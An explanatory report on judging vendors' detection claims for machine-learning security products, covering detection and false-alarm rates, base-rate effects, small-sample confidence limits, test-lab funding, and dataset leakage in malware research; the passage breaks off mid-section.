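# Verifying vendor claims about machine learning in cybersecurity products

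## What these products do and who evaluates them

Malware and intrusion detectors are programs that classify files, running programs and network traffic as malicious or harmless. Malware is software written to do harm, such as ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment. An intrusion is an attacker's entry into a computer or network. Many detectors are part of endpoint products, security software that blocks or reports attacks on the computer or server where it runs. Most vendors now advertise machine learning and promote their products with figures such as "99% detection" or "100% protection".

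Checking a vendor's figure means finding out what was counted, on which data, and with which parts of the product switched on. Because of how these products work, several quite different figures can all be true of the same product.

### Signatures and learned detectors

The oldest method is signature matching. An analyst takes apart known malware, finds a sequence of bytes that identifies it, and adds the sequence to a blocklist. The product then flags any file that contains the sequence as malicious. *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026) reports that products from Apple, Bitdefender, Microsoft and CrowdStrike use signatures, and that vendors often add an allowlist of known harmless programs. Signatures are fast to check and easy to add, but they give only a yes or no answer and can miss malware whose bytes have changed, even if it behaves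 the same.

Developers build a machine-learning detector by collecting files already labelled malicious or harmless, describing each file by a set of measurable features, and training a model to separate the two groups. The model gives each new file a score, usually read as the probability that the file is malicious, and the product raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. The detector can catch malware that no analyst has yet examined. It will also miss some malicious files and flag some harmless ones, so its quality depends on how often it makes each mistake.

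Learned detectors differ in what they inspect. A static detector reads a file's code and metadata before the file runs. A behavioural detector works from what a program does while running, such as which files it opens, which processes it starts and which addresses it contacts. The product can record this behaviour in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it runs a suspect file on purpose, or on the user's own computer, where the program can do real damage. Network detectors mostly work differently. *Machine Learning (In) Security* (Ceschin, Gomes and colleagues, 2020) describes malware detection as sorting into two classes, whereas intrusion detection mostly looks for departures from a baseline, such as a machine contacting a host it does not normally contact. Such departures are not always attacks, so the system's false alarms depend a good deal on how regular the network's activity was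 beforehand.

In the 2010s, newer companies such as Cylance and SentinelOne sold machine learning as a break with antivirus software, which they portrayed as little more than signature matching. SecurityWeek's *Inside The Competitive Testing Battlefield of Endpoint Security* described the dispute in 2016, when Sophos was accusing Cylance of unfair comparative tests. One research firm estimated at the time that the "next-generation" vendors had about $1.25 billion of a $9 billion market. Most established vendors already had machine learning components, many newcomers used traditional techniques, and Andy Patel of F-Secure called the division "purely a marketing concept". By the end of 2017, Microsoft was describing its use of deep neural networks in the antivirus program built into Windows. In August 2025, it presented Project Ire, in which a language model uses reverse-engineering tools to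 analyze a program and judge whether it is malicious. *Elastic puts AI agents to work on the SOC alert backlog* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Elastic added AI agents in November 2026 to handle the backlog of alerts waiting for human analysts. *Microsoft Takes Perception Agentic Security Platform Out of Preview* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Microsoft put Perception, which coordinates AI agents in attacking and defending roles, on general sale the same month. Claims about these newer products may be as much about analysts' workload as about detection.

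### One file through a layered product

Commercial products run the methods in sequence, starting with the fastest. Ponte and colleagues put the time per file at hundredths of a second for a signature check, fractions of a second for a static model and several seconds for a behavioural model. If an early layer can classify a file with confidence, later layers don't check it.

Microsoft (2017) gives an unusually detailed account of how one file passed through such a chain. On 24 October 2017, a user in St Petersburg downloaded Bad Rabbit, a new piece of ransomware disguised as a Flash Player update. The antivirus program on the computer rated the file suspicious and queried Microsoft's cloud service, where models using the file's metadata also found it suspicious, but not enough to block it. The service had the computer lock the file and upload a copy. Within seconds, a deep neural network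 analysed the copy and estimated an 81.6% probability that it was malware. This was below Microsoft's default blocking threshold of 90%, which was meant to avoid blocking legitimate programs, so the product released the file and the ransomware ran.

Eight more people fell victim in the minutes that followed. Meanwhile, the cloud service ran the file in a sandbox and recorded the changes it made. A neural network that used both the file and its behaviour then scored it at 90.7%. When a tenth customer downloaded Bad Rabbit at 11:31, the product blocked it immediately. After that, the product could block the file by its hash alone, a short fingerprint of its contents.

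Microsoft's current documentation lists a further layer, a monitor on the computer, supported by machine-learning models in the cloud, that follows running processes and blocks certain sequences of behaviour. Human analysts are the last layer. Ponte and colleagues describe experts examining a subset of files by hand, looking for new threats and for harmless programs that the models misjudge. Analysts can change a test result so much that Microsoft advises customers who stage attacks on their own systems to demand one run without analysts and another with them.

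The Bad Rabbit case could be scored as a success or a miss, depending on what was tested, when, and with which settings. A researcher who tested only the neural network and took its most likely label would record a success. A laboratory that tested the product would record a miss at 11:17 and a success at 11:31. Microsoft added that a more aggressive setting could have protected the first victim, at a higher risk of false alarms. The case shows how such a delay can happen but not how often, because Microsoft said only that these delays were increasingly rare and gave no rate.

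### The basic measures

Suppose that a detector examines 10,000 files, of which 100 are malicious. The numbers here are invented.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious files | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless files | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 189 | 9,811 | 10,000 |

The detection rate is the share of malicious files that the detector flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Research papers call it recall or the true positive rate. The false-alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of harmless files that the detector flags, here 99 of 9,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged files that are malicious, here 90 of 189, or about 48%. The base rate is the share of all files that are malicious, here 1%. Some papers also report an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, which is 0.62 here.

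Raising the threshold makes the detector flag fewer files, both malicious and harmless, so it raises fewer false alarms but misses more malware. A detection rate alone is therefore weak evidence of a detector's quality, since one that flagged every file would score 100%. Precision also depends on the proportion of files that are malicious. On an equal mix of malicious and harmless files, the same detector's precision would be about 99%.

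Press coverage of Project Ire shows how easily these measures get mixed up. Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* gives a precision of 0.98 and a detection rate of 0.83 on public collections of Windows drivers. Microsoft also tried the system on about 4,000 harder files that its automated systems had not classified. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported a precision of 0.89, a detection rate of 0.26 and a false-alarm rate of 4% on these files. Nearly nine in ten alarms were right, but the system missed about three quarters of the malware. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the system had correctly classified nearly nine out of ten malicious files in the same test, which confuses precision with the detection rate and more than triples the apparent performance. Microsoft called the result "moderate" but still planned to use the prototype inside its Defender organisation.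 High precision with a low detection rate can be a reasonable trade-off for a tool that confirms suspicions.

A product can protect a computer from far more malware than one of its components detects. For its *Malware Protection Test* (2026), the Austrian laboratory AV-Comparatives tested 20 consumer products on 10,000 malware samples. Its staff scanned the samples with the computer offline, scanned them again with a connection to the vendor's cloud, and then ran whatever the product had not yet detected. On average, the products detected 91.2% offline and 96.8% online, and protected the computer in 99.79% of cases once the samples could run. For Panda's product, the three figures were 56.1%, 88.2% and 99.17%. The offline scan uses signatures and rules as well as any learned model, so it doesn't measure the model alone. Quoting the first figure as "Panda's detection rate" would still greatly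 understate the protection a connected user gets, while quoting only the last would leave out Panda's 54 false alarms, against an average of 14. Even products that share an engine can perform differently. Fortect and F-Secure both license theirs from Avira and had identical scan results, but Fortect raised 10 false alarms and F-Secure raised 19.

A component can also score lower as one layer of a product than when tested alone. *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (Kaya, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examines behavioural models that detect about 95% of malware in sandbox tests at a 1% false-alarm rate. When the researchers adjusted the test to the kind of file that earlier layers leave unresolved, detection dropped to about 60%. They also tested models on roughly a million recordings of program behaviour that an antivirus vendor had gathered from real computers.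 Models trained on sandbox data detected about 17% of the malware, and models trained on the real recordings about 49%. All the malware in that collection had evaded the vendor's defences at the time, so these percentages describe what a last layer catches among the hardest cases, not the share of all malware that a finished product catches.

### Vendors, laboratories and academics

A vendor can see more of how its product performs than anyone else can, because it knows the models and thresholds and receives telemetry, the reports that its software sends back from customers' machines. Kaya and colleagues observe that mainly vendors have access to such data. But the vendor also pays for its own tests, picks the data, decides what to publish and earns more if the results look good. Some published numbers cannot be checked even in principle. Microsoft states in its documentation that its antivirus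 program blocks five billion threats a month, but readers cannot calculate a detection rate from that figure without knowing how many threats the program missed.

Test laboratories examine the products of several vendors and publish or sell the results. They install the finished product and expose it to attacks, so they measure something close to what a customer buys, and they can put rivals through the same samples. They have little view of the inside. Their money comes largely from the companies they test, under arrangements that differ:

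- SE Labs' *Public and private testing* explains that most of its work is private. It funds its comparative tests through consultancy for vendors, who must agree to publication before a test starts. A vendor that pays for a report on its product alone may decide after seeing the result. SE Labs publishes no comparison sponsored by one of the competitors, partly because readers might wonder how many unpublished attempts came first.
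- AV-Comparatives' *Funding* lists public subsidies, commissioned tests, and vendors' fees for consultancy and for the right to display its logos. Entry to its public test series is free.

A laboratory needs vendors as customers, but its logo is worth nothing to them unless readers trust its verdicts. These two needs conflict. When vendors can withhold bad results from single-product tests, the published reports make products look better than they are on average. AV-Comparatives' *List of AV Testing Labs* notes that certificates usually omit how many attempts a product needed to pass. Carl Gottlieb, who sold Cylance's products, told SecurityWeek that laboratories design methods to suit the vendors who fund them. He had a commercial interest in saying so, but that does not invalidate the concern.

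The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), an association of security vendors and test laboratories, sets rules for how tests are run. A test can comply with these rules without every vendor's cooperation. AMTSO's *SE Labs Q3 2026 Endpoint Protection* (2026) lists two vendors as participants with guaranteed rights and 19 as merely "included". TotalAV, one of the 19, complained that the laboratory had never contacted it. AMTSO confirmed the test as compliant, and its record lists a public test plan and a notice to a contact list.

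Academics publish their methods, and often their data, so that others can repeat the work. Universities and public funders pay for most of it, and researchers are rewarded with publication, which tends to favour new methods that beat older ones. Academics usually lack access to the product. Ponte and colleagues say that industrial secrecy has led researchers to test single components in isolation, and Kaya and colleagues had to reconstruct a typical chain of components from vendors' public documents. Academic evaluation is also not fully independent of the industry. Researchers often take their labels from VirusTotal, a service that checks a file with dozens of antivirus engines. Ceschin and colleagues warn that those labels may need 20 or 30 days to settle after a threat appears. VirusTotal cautions that vendors often configure their engines differently for the service, so a verdict there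 may differ from that of the product on sale. Ceschin and colleagues also warn of leakage, where information from the future reaches a model in training and inflates its score.

### Why buyers cannot easily observe quality

The economist George Akerlof used second-hand cars to explain what happens when sellers know more than buyers. A buyer who cannot tell a good car from a bad one, a "lemon", will offer only the price of an average car. Owners of the best cars withdraw them because that price is too low. Average quality falls, buyers lower their offers, and owners of the next-best cars withdraw theirs too. In the extreme case, only lemons are left. Schneier (2007) argued in *A Security Market for Lemons* that the computer security market has many of the same features.

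Woods and Moore explain in *Cyber warranties* that buyers are poorly placed to judge a security product because it appears to work until an attack takes place. A year without incidents could mean that the product is excellent, or that it is useless and nobody attacked it. Vendors' reputations are slow to reflect the quality of their products because companies keep their incidents confidential. Certification and lawsuits also have weaknesses, since vendors can shop around for a lenient certifier and a customer who sues must show that this product, and not another defence, caused the loss. Woods and Moore examined 15 warranties that vendors attached to security products. Ten promised only to repair or replace the product, and the five that covered the costs of an attack carried many conditions and exclusions. They concluded that warranties shift little risk to the vendor, although buyers can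 learn from the fine print what a product cannot do.

Grigg (2008), in *The Market for Silver Bullets*, argued that neither buyers nor sellers of security have enough information for a rational decision, unlike in Akerlof's used-car market, where the dealer knows which cars are bad. The *Cybersecurity Technology Efficacy Research Report V1.0* (2020) instead supports Akerlof's "lemons" account, in which an imbalance of information leads vendors to sell weaker products. Disclosure would help considerably if vendors know how good their products are, but if they don't, someone has to measure that first. Both accounts seem partly right. Microsoft could count its nine Bad Rabbit victims because a later layer caught the file, but a vendor has no such count for malware that none of its layers flags.

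Large buyers can get around the problem by testing products themselves. Security chiefs told SecurityWeek in 2016 that they paid little attention to vendors' claims and tried products in their own networks, in one case for at least 90 days. Smaller firms can rarely do that, and a consultant to such firms said they would want an independent test before switching. The lemons argument therefore applies most strongly to buyers who have only published figures to go on.

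## Turning a marketing claim into a testable statement

Buyers who have only a published figure can still work out what it leaves open. "Stops 99% of threats" cannot be true or false until someone says what counts as a threat and what counts as stopping it. A fuller version, for an invented product with invented numbers, might read:

> Version 8.2, with default settings and a connection to the vendor's cloud, blocked 990 of 1,000 malicious Windows programs before they did any harm. A laboratory collected the programs from live websites in June 2026, and two analysts confirmed that each was malicious. With the same settings, the product blocked 5 of 50,000 harmless programs taken from office computers. The antivirus program built into Windows, tested on the same items, blocked 985 of the malicious programs and 4 of the harmless ones.

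This is long for an advertisement, but another laboratory could repeat the test and find the claim wrong.

### What each missing part can hide

"Threats" can mean files, web addresses, emails or whole attacks, and some of these are much easier to stop than others. In SE Labs' *Security Evaluation Test Report Enterprise Endpoint Security* (2025), Trellix's product faced 75 general attacks, which used malicious emails and websites then in circulation, and 25 targeted attacks, in which the testers behaved like hackers. It protected the computer in 96% of all the attacks, but in only 84% (21 of 25) of the targeted ones. Its "protection accuracy" rating, which deducts extra points for a compromised computer, was 93%. Its "total accuracy" rating, which also includes points for leaving harmless programs alone, was 97%. Trellix could truthfully have advertised any of these four percentages.

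The word "stops" needs the same care, because a product can detect an attack without preventing it. SE Labs' *Security Evaluation Test Report Enterprise Endpoint Security* (2026), which covers April to June 2026, reports that Microsoft's product detected all 100 attacks but that two of them still compromised the computer.

If a claim has no dates, the vendor can keep quoting its best result after the product or the threats have changed. Trellix's protection accuracy was 93% in SE Labs' July 2025 report, 93% that September and 99% in the 2026 round, while Microsoft's fell from 99% to 98% to 96% over the same three rounds. Dates also show whether the malware in the test was already in circulation when the vendor built the detector. If it was, the test is weak evidence of how well the detector catches new malware.

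Someone also has to decide which test items are malicious, and the answer can change within days. Microsoft's *Ire identifies another LOTUSLITE specimen* describes a backdoor, a program that gives an attacker remote control. On 28 May 2026, 1 of 72 engines on VirusTotal flagged it, and a week later 7 of 70 did. A test that labelled files by a majority of engines would have counted it as harmless on both dates and recorded a false alarm for any product that caught it. Experts make mistakes too. Mike Walker of Microsoft told Help Net Security that Project Ire, the company's AI malware analyst, had several times contradicted a human expert and turned out to be right. If the vendor labels the items itself, it can call the ones its product got wrong doubtful and drop them from the test.

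The detection rate and the false-alarm rate must come from the same threshold. Otherwise a vendor can take the detection rate from an aggressive setting and the false-alarm rate from a cautious one, and advertise a combination that no customer can get. A claim that omits the version and settings can also mislead, because few customers may run the tested configuration. SE Labs lists each product's build at the start and end of its test, and sets products up as their vendors recommend. CrowdStrike's Falcon went from version 7.26 to 7.28 during the 2025 test, so even this carefully documented result applies to a range of versions.

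Finally, a figure means little without an alternative to compare it with. Five of the seven products in the September 2025 report stopped all 100 attacks, and Microsoft's stopped 99. In this test, a customer who switched from Microsoft's product to any of those five would have blocked one more attack out of 100.

### How the base rate limits precision

The false-alarm rate is probably the missing part that matters most in daily use. Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that this rate is the limiting factor in an intrusion detector's performance, because attacks are so rare among the events the detector examines.

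Suppose that a company's computers handle 1,000,000 files a day, of which 100 are malicious, and that a detector catches 99% of the malicious ones. It flags 99 of them and misses one. If its false-alarm rate is 0.1%, it also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless files. Only 99 of roughly 1,099 alarms are then real, a precision of about 9%. The same detection rate gives very different results at other false-alarm rates:

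| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Malicious files caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10,000 | 99 | 1% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 99 | 9% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 99 | 50% |
| 0.001% | about 10 | 99 | 91% |

In general, if *b* is the base rate, *D* the detection rate and *F* the false-alarm rate,

precision = *bD* / (*bD* + (1 − *b*)*F*).

When malicious items are rare, false alarms outnumber real ones once *F* exceeds roughly *b* times *D*, which is about 0.01% here. Better detection hardly helps, since even a detector that caught all 100 malicious files would have a precision of only 9% at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

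Overall accuracy, the share of all files classified correctly, hides the problem. The detector with 1,000 false alarms a day is 99.9% accurate, but a program that never raised an alarm would be 99.99% accurate.

Axelsson's example was a small network that produced 1,000,000 log records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records. Even a detector that caught every trace would need a false-alarm rate of 0.001% for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson doubted that any detector could reach that rate while catching at least half of the intrusions. He also believed that staff whose alarms were mostly false would soon learn to ignore them all, even if they had time to investigate each one.

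He acknowledged that he had assumed these frequencies because hardly any data on real intrusions existed. The calculation also depends on what counts as one item. If a product groups a thousand log records into one event and raises at most one alarm per event, it examines far fewer items, and a larger share of them are malicious. A vendor can therefore make its false-alarm rate look smaller by counting smaller items. The number of false alarms per day on a network of stated size is harder to manipulate.

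### What a perfect score can support

CrowdStrike (2025) announced on 29 October that Falcon had scored 100% on all three of SE Labs' ratings that September (protection, leaving harmless items alone, and the two combined) and had produced "zero false positives". The announcement says in one place that the test used 75 targeted attacks and 25 general ones, and in another that it used 25 targeted and 75 general. According to SE Labs' report, 75 were general and 25 were targeted.

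A product that stops all 100 attacks in a test might still miss others. If it misses a share *p* of all attacks, and the test attacks are independent, its chance of stopping *n* in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 3% and *n* = 100, that chance is just under 5%. A perfect score against 100 attacks is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true miss rate of up to about 3%. With 50 attacks, the limit is about 6%.

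Doctors face the same problem when a surgeon reports an operation with no complications so far. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended a shortcut: after *n* cases without the event, the upper limit on its rate is 3/*n*, provided that *n* is above 30. A vendor would therefore need about 300 attacks without a miss to support "stops at least 99%", and about 3,000 to support 99.9%. Statistical software may give a slightly higher limit, about 3.6% instead of 3% for 100 attacks without a miss. As GraphPad's *The meaning of 95% confidence when the numerator is zero* explains, its program leaves a 2.5% chance that the true rate lies above the limit, while the shortcut leaves 5%.

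Falcon's perfect score on the targeted attacks, which a large company may fear most, rests on 25 attempts, so its true miss rate could be as high as 11%. "Zero false positives" rests on 100 harmless applications and websites, so the false-alarm rate could be as high as 3%. In the example of a million files a day, that would mean 30,000 false alarms. Falcon's real rate is surely far lower, since nobody would keep a product that raised so many, but 100 items are too few to show it. None of the 100 came from the laboratory's least popular category, and a detector may be most likely to go wrong on rarely used software.

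The limits account only for chance. They assume that the attacks are a random sample of those a customer will face, but SE Labs chose the attacks and built the targeted ones with free, publicly available hacking tools. Attacks built with the same tools may well succeed or fail together, in which case 25 attempts provide less evidence than 25 independent ones would. SE Labs also says that it writes no unique malware, so there is "no technical reason" for any vendor to do poorly. A perfect score is therefore close to what the lab expects of a well-known product.

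The "100%" is also rounded. Falcon blocked 99 attacks outright and neutralised one that had already started to run, which earned it 398 out of 400 points. The other four products with a 100% protection rating scored 399 or 400. CrowdStrike's announcement omits the points and the four rivals but links to the report that contains both. A testable version of the claim would be that Falcon 7.26 to 7.28 stopped all 75 general and 25 targeted attacks that SE Labs ran between 23 June and 26 August 2025, one of them after it had started, and wrongly blocked none of 100 harmless items. It would also state that four of six competitors stopped every attack.

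Samples of this size make it hard to rank products. Trellix missed four attacks and five rivals missed none. If two equally good products miss four attacks between them, and no attack is missed by both, there is a one in eight chance that one product missed all four. Trellix was also rated 93% in the previous round, which makes bad luck a less likely explanation. Pooling several rounds gives a better estimate, as long as the vendor doesn't choose which rounds to include.

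### Project Ire, a claim published with its measures

Microsoft's August 2025 announcement of Project Ire included much of what a testable claim needs. The company reported two tests and said where the tested files came from.

| | Windows drivers | Hard files |
|---|---|---|
| Files tested | not stated | nearly 4,000 |
| Precision | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Detection rate | 0.83 | 0.26 |
| False-alarm rate | 2% | 4% |
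| All files classified correctly | 90% | not stated |

Drivers are programs that let Windows control hardware. The malicious ones came from a public database of drivers that attackers use to get around security controls, and the harmless ones came from Windows Update. None of Microsoft's automated tools could classify the hard files, which were waiting for expert analysts. These files all dated from after the training cutoff of Project Ire's language models, so the models could not have read about them in training. Microsoft did not say this about the drivers.

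Precision fell only from 0.98 to 0.89 between the two tests, but the detection rate fell by more than two-thirds. If Microsoft had published only precision, the system would have looked almost as good on the hard files as on the drivers.

Microsoft did not publish the share of malicious files in each test, but the precision, detection rate and false-alarm rate imply that it was just over half. The hard files therefore included roughly 2,200 malicious ones. Project Ire caught about 580 of these and missed about 1,640, with some 70 false alarms, so it classified about 57% of the hard files correctly. Labelling every file malicious would have scored about 55%, but with around 1,800 false alarms. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure for a tool that is meant to be reliable when it calls a file malicious.

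Precision is high in this test because so many of the files are malicious. If only 1% were malicious, the same detection and false-alarm rates would give a precision of about 30% for the drivers and 6% for the hard files. Microsoft drew the hard files from a real work queue, so 0.89 may be the right figure for that queue, but it would be far too high for a product that scanned every file on a customer's computer.

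Microsoft did not say how many drivers it tested, so nobody can put confidence limits on those results. It also did not name the language models, explain how it decided which of the hard files were malicious, or compare Project Ire's speed and error rate with those of human analysts. It did report that its other automated tools had classified none of the hard files, which is a useful baseline. Project Ire improved on it by catching a quarter of the malware among those files.

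Like The Hacker News, SecurityWeek mistook precision on the hard files for the detection rate, although its next sentence gave the right figure. The Decoder's *Microsoft unveils Project Ire, an AI system that automatically detects malware* made a different mistake. It reported that the system caught 90% of malicious drivers, but 90% was the share of all drivers it classified correctly.

### Harmless items that look dangerous

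A false-alarm rate depends on which harmless items the tester picks. All seven products in SE Labs' 2025 test allowed all 100 harmless items, so that part of the test could not distinguish between them. AWS's Deception Benchmark, released in September 2026, instead uses harmless items that are hard to recognize as safe. It tests whether language models can tell vulnerable code from safe code that resembles it. Finding vulnerabilities is a different job from detecting malware, but the same measures apply.

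AWS's *The state of AI for security* describes a web application that puts a user's input into a database query. This looks vulnerable to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form. In the safe version, the program passes the input separately from the command, so the database never runs it. Other samples keep the code the same but change its surroundings, for instance by adding a network rule that blocks the attack. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *AWS puts AI vulnerability detection to the test*, AWS tried its samples on leading models and discarded those the models classified easily. About half of the 9,695 scored samples are safe.

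AWS tested 12 models, first with a direct question and then with a prompt that demanded proof of an exploit. These four show the range:

| Model | Prompt | Safe code flagged | Vulnerable code missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | direct | 99.0% | 0.0% |
| Mistral Large | proof of exploit | 49.3% | 20.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | direct | 91.3% | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | proof of exploit | 42.7% | 7.0% |
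| GPT-5.4 | direct | 81.0% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | proof of exploit | 10.1% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | direct | 41.5% | 5.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | proof of exploit | 24.9% | 16.8% |

A vendor could build a product on Mistral Large, use the direct question as its prompt and advertise that it "finds 100% of vulnerabilities". On this benchmark the claim would be true to the nearest tenth of a percent, but the product would be useless because it would also flag nearly all the safe code. Demanding proof reduced false alarms for every model, but the models then missed between 7% and 44% of the vulnerabilities. Changing the prompt works much like moving a threshold, so a claim about such a product has to state both the model and the prompt. No combination of model and prompt kept both the false alarm rate and the miss rate below 10%, which AWS considers the minimum for practical use.

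The labels seem sound. Several reviewers checked each one without seeing the others' verdicts, and AWS moved disputed samples out of the scored set. A human check of 100 randomly chosen samples found no wrong labels. By the 3/*n* rule, up to 3% of the labels could still be wrong, which is far too few to explain false-alarm rates of 40% or more.

These rates are not forecasts for ordinary code, because AWS kept only samples that models found difficult, and most safe code contains nothing suspicious. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026), a paper that argues for specialised security models, found false-alarm rates between 15% and 46% for general-purpose models on a different set of 150 samples. One of those models, Claude Opus 4.7, flagged 85.5% of the safe code in AWS's direct test. The choice of samples and prompts can evidently change a model's false-alarm rate several-fold.

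AWS also gave each model a single attempt without tools, whereas commercial products often check their findings in several steps. AWS argues that extra steps can't supply understanding that the model lacks, but it didn't test any such product. It also didn't test GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model mentioned in its post, so the newest models may do better.

Half of the benchmark's samples are vulnerable, which makes precision higher than it would be on code with fewer vulnerabilities. Even so, the direct question gave a precision of only 52% to 71%. GPT-5.4 with the stricter prompt had the lowest false-alarm rate, but its precision would be about 6% if only 1% of the code under review were vulnerable. A code-review product's precision in daily use will depend on how much of the customer's safe code looks dangerous, which a vendor can find out only by running the product on similar code.

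## Checking the data behind a malware-detection score

A malware-detection score depends on the choice of files as much as on the detector. Developers usually collect one large set of labelled files, train a detector on part of it and test it on the rest. Many use ten-fold cross-validation. They split the files at random into ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, repeat until each part has served as the test, and average the results. A random split works well when new files resemble old ones. But malware keeps changing, partly because its writers want to get past detectors, so a random split can give a higher score than the detector will achieve for any customer.

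### How a score comes out too high

Malware writers often release many slightly altered copies of one program. Suppose a test contains 1,000 malicious files, of which 700 are near-copies of files in the training set. A detector that catches every near-copy but only 40% of the other 300 will score 82%. That score is correct for this mix of files, but it greatly overstates how well the detector handles unfamiliar malware.

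A random split also ignores when samples appeared. If a ransomware family appears in March and new variants follow until December, the developers may train on the December variants and test on the March original, even though no customer could have had that detector in March. Ceschin and colleagues point out that DREBIN, a popular collection of Android malware, gives no dates for its apps, so every study that uses it is open to this error.

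Malicious and harmless files may also come from different periods or places. If all the malicious apps date from 2012 and all the harmless ones from 2016, a detector can separate them by looking for Android functions introduced in between. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) demonstrated the same problem with app stores. They combined 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play with 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese stores, and a well-known detector called Drebin caught 96% of the malware. It caught 85% when the malicious apps also came from Google Play. The address play.google.com was among the five features that counted most towards a "harmless" verdict, so the detector had partly learned to recognise the store. Overall accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, which obscured the larger drop in malware caught.

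Researchers can easily take their benign and malicious apps from different stores by mistake. About 80% of the apps in AndroZoo, a large public collection, come from Google Play, but among the apps that at least ten antivirus engines flag, about 70% come from Chinese stores.

An unrealistically high share of malware in the test data inflates precision and therefore the F1 score. A program that labeled every file malicious would have an F1 score of 0.95 if 90% of the test files were malicious, but only 0.18 if 10% were.

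Finally, developers can tune the threshold on the test files. Suppose a vendor runs a detector on 1,000 harmless files, sets the threshold just above the highest score among them and reports no false alarms. On new files of the same kind, the detector will on average wrongly flag about one in 1,000, or about 1,000 a day in the earlier example of a million files. The vendor can avoid this by setting the threshold on separate files before the test.

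### TESSERACT

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured how far wrong dates and unrealistic shares of malware had raised the scores of published Android detectors. They proposed three constraints for a realistic test:

- Every training file must be older than every test file.
- Within each slot of the test period, such as a month, the malicious and harmless files must come from the same time window.
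- The share of malware among the test files must be close to the share in actual use.

TESSERACT uses 10% malware in its Android test data because the available estimates ranged from 6% to about 19%. Developers may still train on a different share. More malware in the training set makes a detector flag more files, so it catches more malware but also raises more false alarms.

The researchers also proposed a measure of performance over time, the "area under time" or AUT. If *f*(*x*ₖ) is the detector's score in month *k* of the test, for instance its F1 score, and the test lasts *N* months, then

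AUT(*f*, *N*) = 1/(*N* − 1) × Σ [*f*(*x*ₖ₊₁) + *f*(*x*ₖ)] / 2,

where the sum runs from *k* = 1 to *N* − 1. In words, it averages each pair of neighbouring months and then averages those results. Monthly scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 give pair averages of 0.8 and 0.6, and so an AUT of 0.7. A detector that scored a steady 0.7 would have the same AUT, so it is still worth asking for the monthly scores.

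Pendlebury and colleagues trained detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from the next two years, using a total of 129,728 apps. In a longer version of *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) extended the test period to four years and used 259,230 apps. The detector MaMaDroid models the order in which an app calls Android functions, and DeepDrebin is a neural network that uses Drebin's features.

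| Test period | Detector | F1 in cross-validation | AUT of F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2016 | Drebin | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| 2015–2016 | MaMaDroid | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| 2015–2018 | Drebin | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| 2015–2018 | DeepDrebin | 0.84 | 0.49 |

Both columns use 10% malware, so the gap between them comes from the dates. The share of malware can matter even more. MaMaDroid's developers reported F1 scores of up to 0.99 on data that was 86% malware. Pendlebury and colleagues trained MaMaDroid on 90% malware and tested it on later apps. It scored 0.96 when 90% of the test apps were malicious and 0.30 when 10% were. A program that flagged every app would have scored 0.95 on the first test, so the 0.96 is almost no evidence that MaMaDroid could tell malicious apps from harmless ones.

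The corrections also changed the ranking. Of the three detectors in the original study, MaMaDroid had the best published score but the worst AUT. The neural network's AUT was the highest, at 0.64, but in the longer test its advantage over Drebin disappeared after the second year.

The ageing detectors mostly failed by missing malware. Averaged over the first two years of the longer test, about 85% of Drebin's alarms were right, but it caught only 49% of the malware. A customer would hardly have noticed the missed malware, since the alarms still looked reliable.

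These results come from detectors that nobody updated, but vendors update theirs all the time. When Kan and colleagues retrained the two detectors every month on all the new apps, the four-year AUT rose to 0.79 for Drebin and 0.82 for DeepDrebin, close to the cross-validation scores. This required labels for 201,490 apps, or about 138 a day, and they cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 a day by hand. Labelling only 1% of each month's apps gave 0.63 and 0.65, respectively. A vendor that can get good labels quickly can therefore avoid much of the loss, but a buyer has to know the update schedule to interpret the score.

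Windows malware may also change more slowly. Kan and colleagues trained a detector on three months of Windows files from EMBER, a public collection, and it had an AUT of 0.80 over the following 21 months. They suggest that Windows itself develops more slowly than Android. But they counted a file as malware only if at least 40 antivirus engines flagged it, which probably left out the malware that is hardest to recognise.

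### Near-copies in a correctly dated test

A test can meet all three TESSERACT constraints and still contain many near-copies of old apps, because new apps reuse old code. Training on files newer than the test files is always a mistake, since no real detector could do it. Near-copies do turn up in real use, so a test that includes them may be realistic, but its score combines what the detector has memorised with what it can recognise in unfamiliar apps.

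A detector works with a numerical description of each app, such as a list of the permissions it requests, and different apps can have the same description. In *The Impact of Train-Test Leakage on Machine Learning-based Android Malware Detection*, Liu, Caragea and colleagues (2024) called a test app "leaked" if its description was identical or nearly identical to a training app's. They scored each detector with and without the leaked apps.

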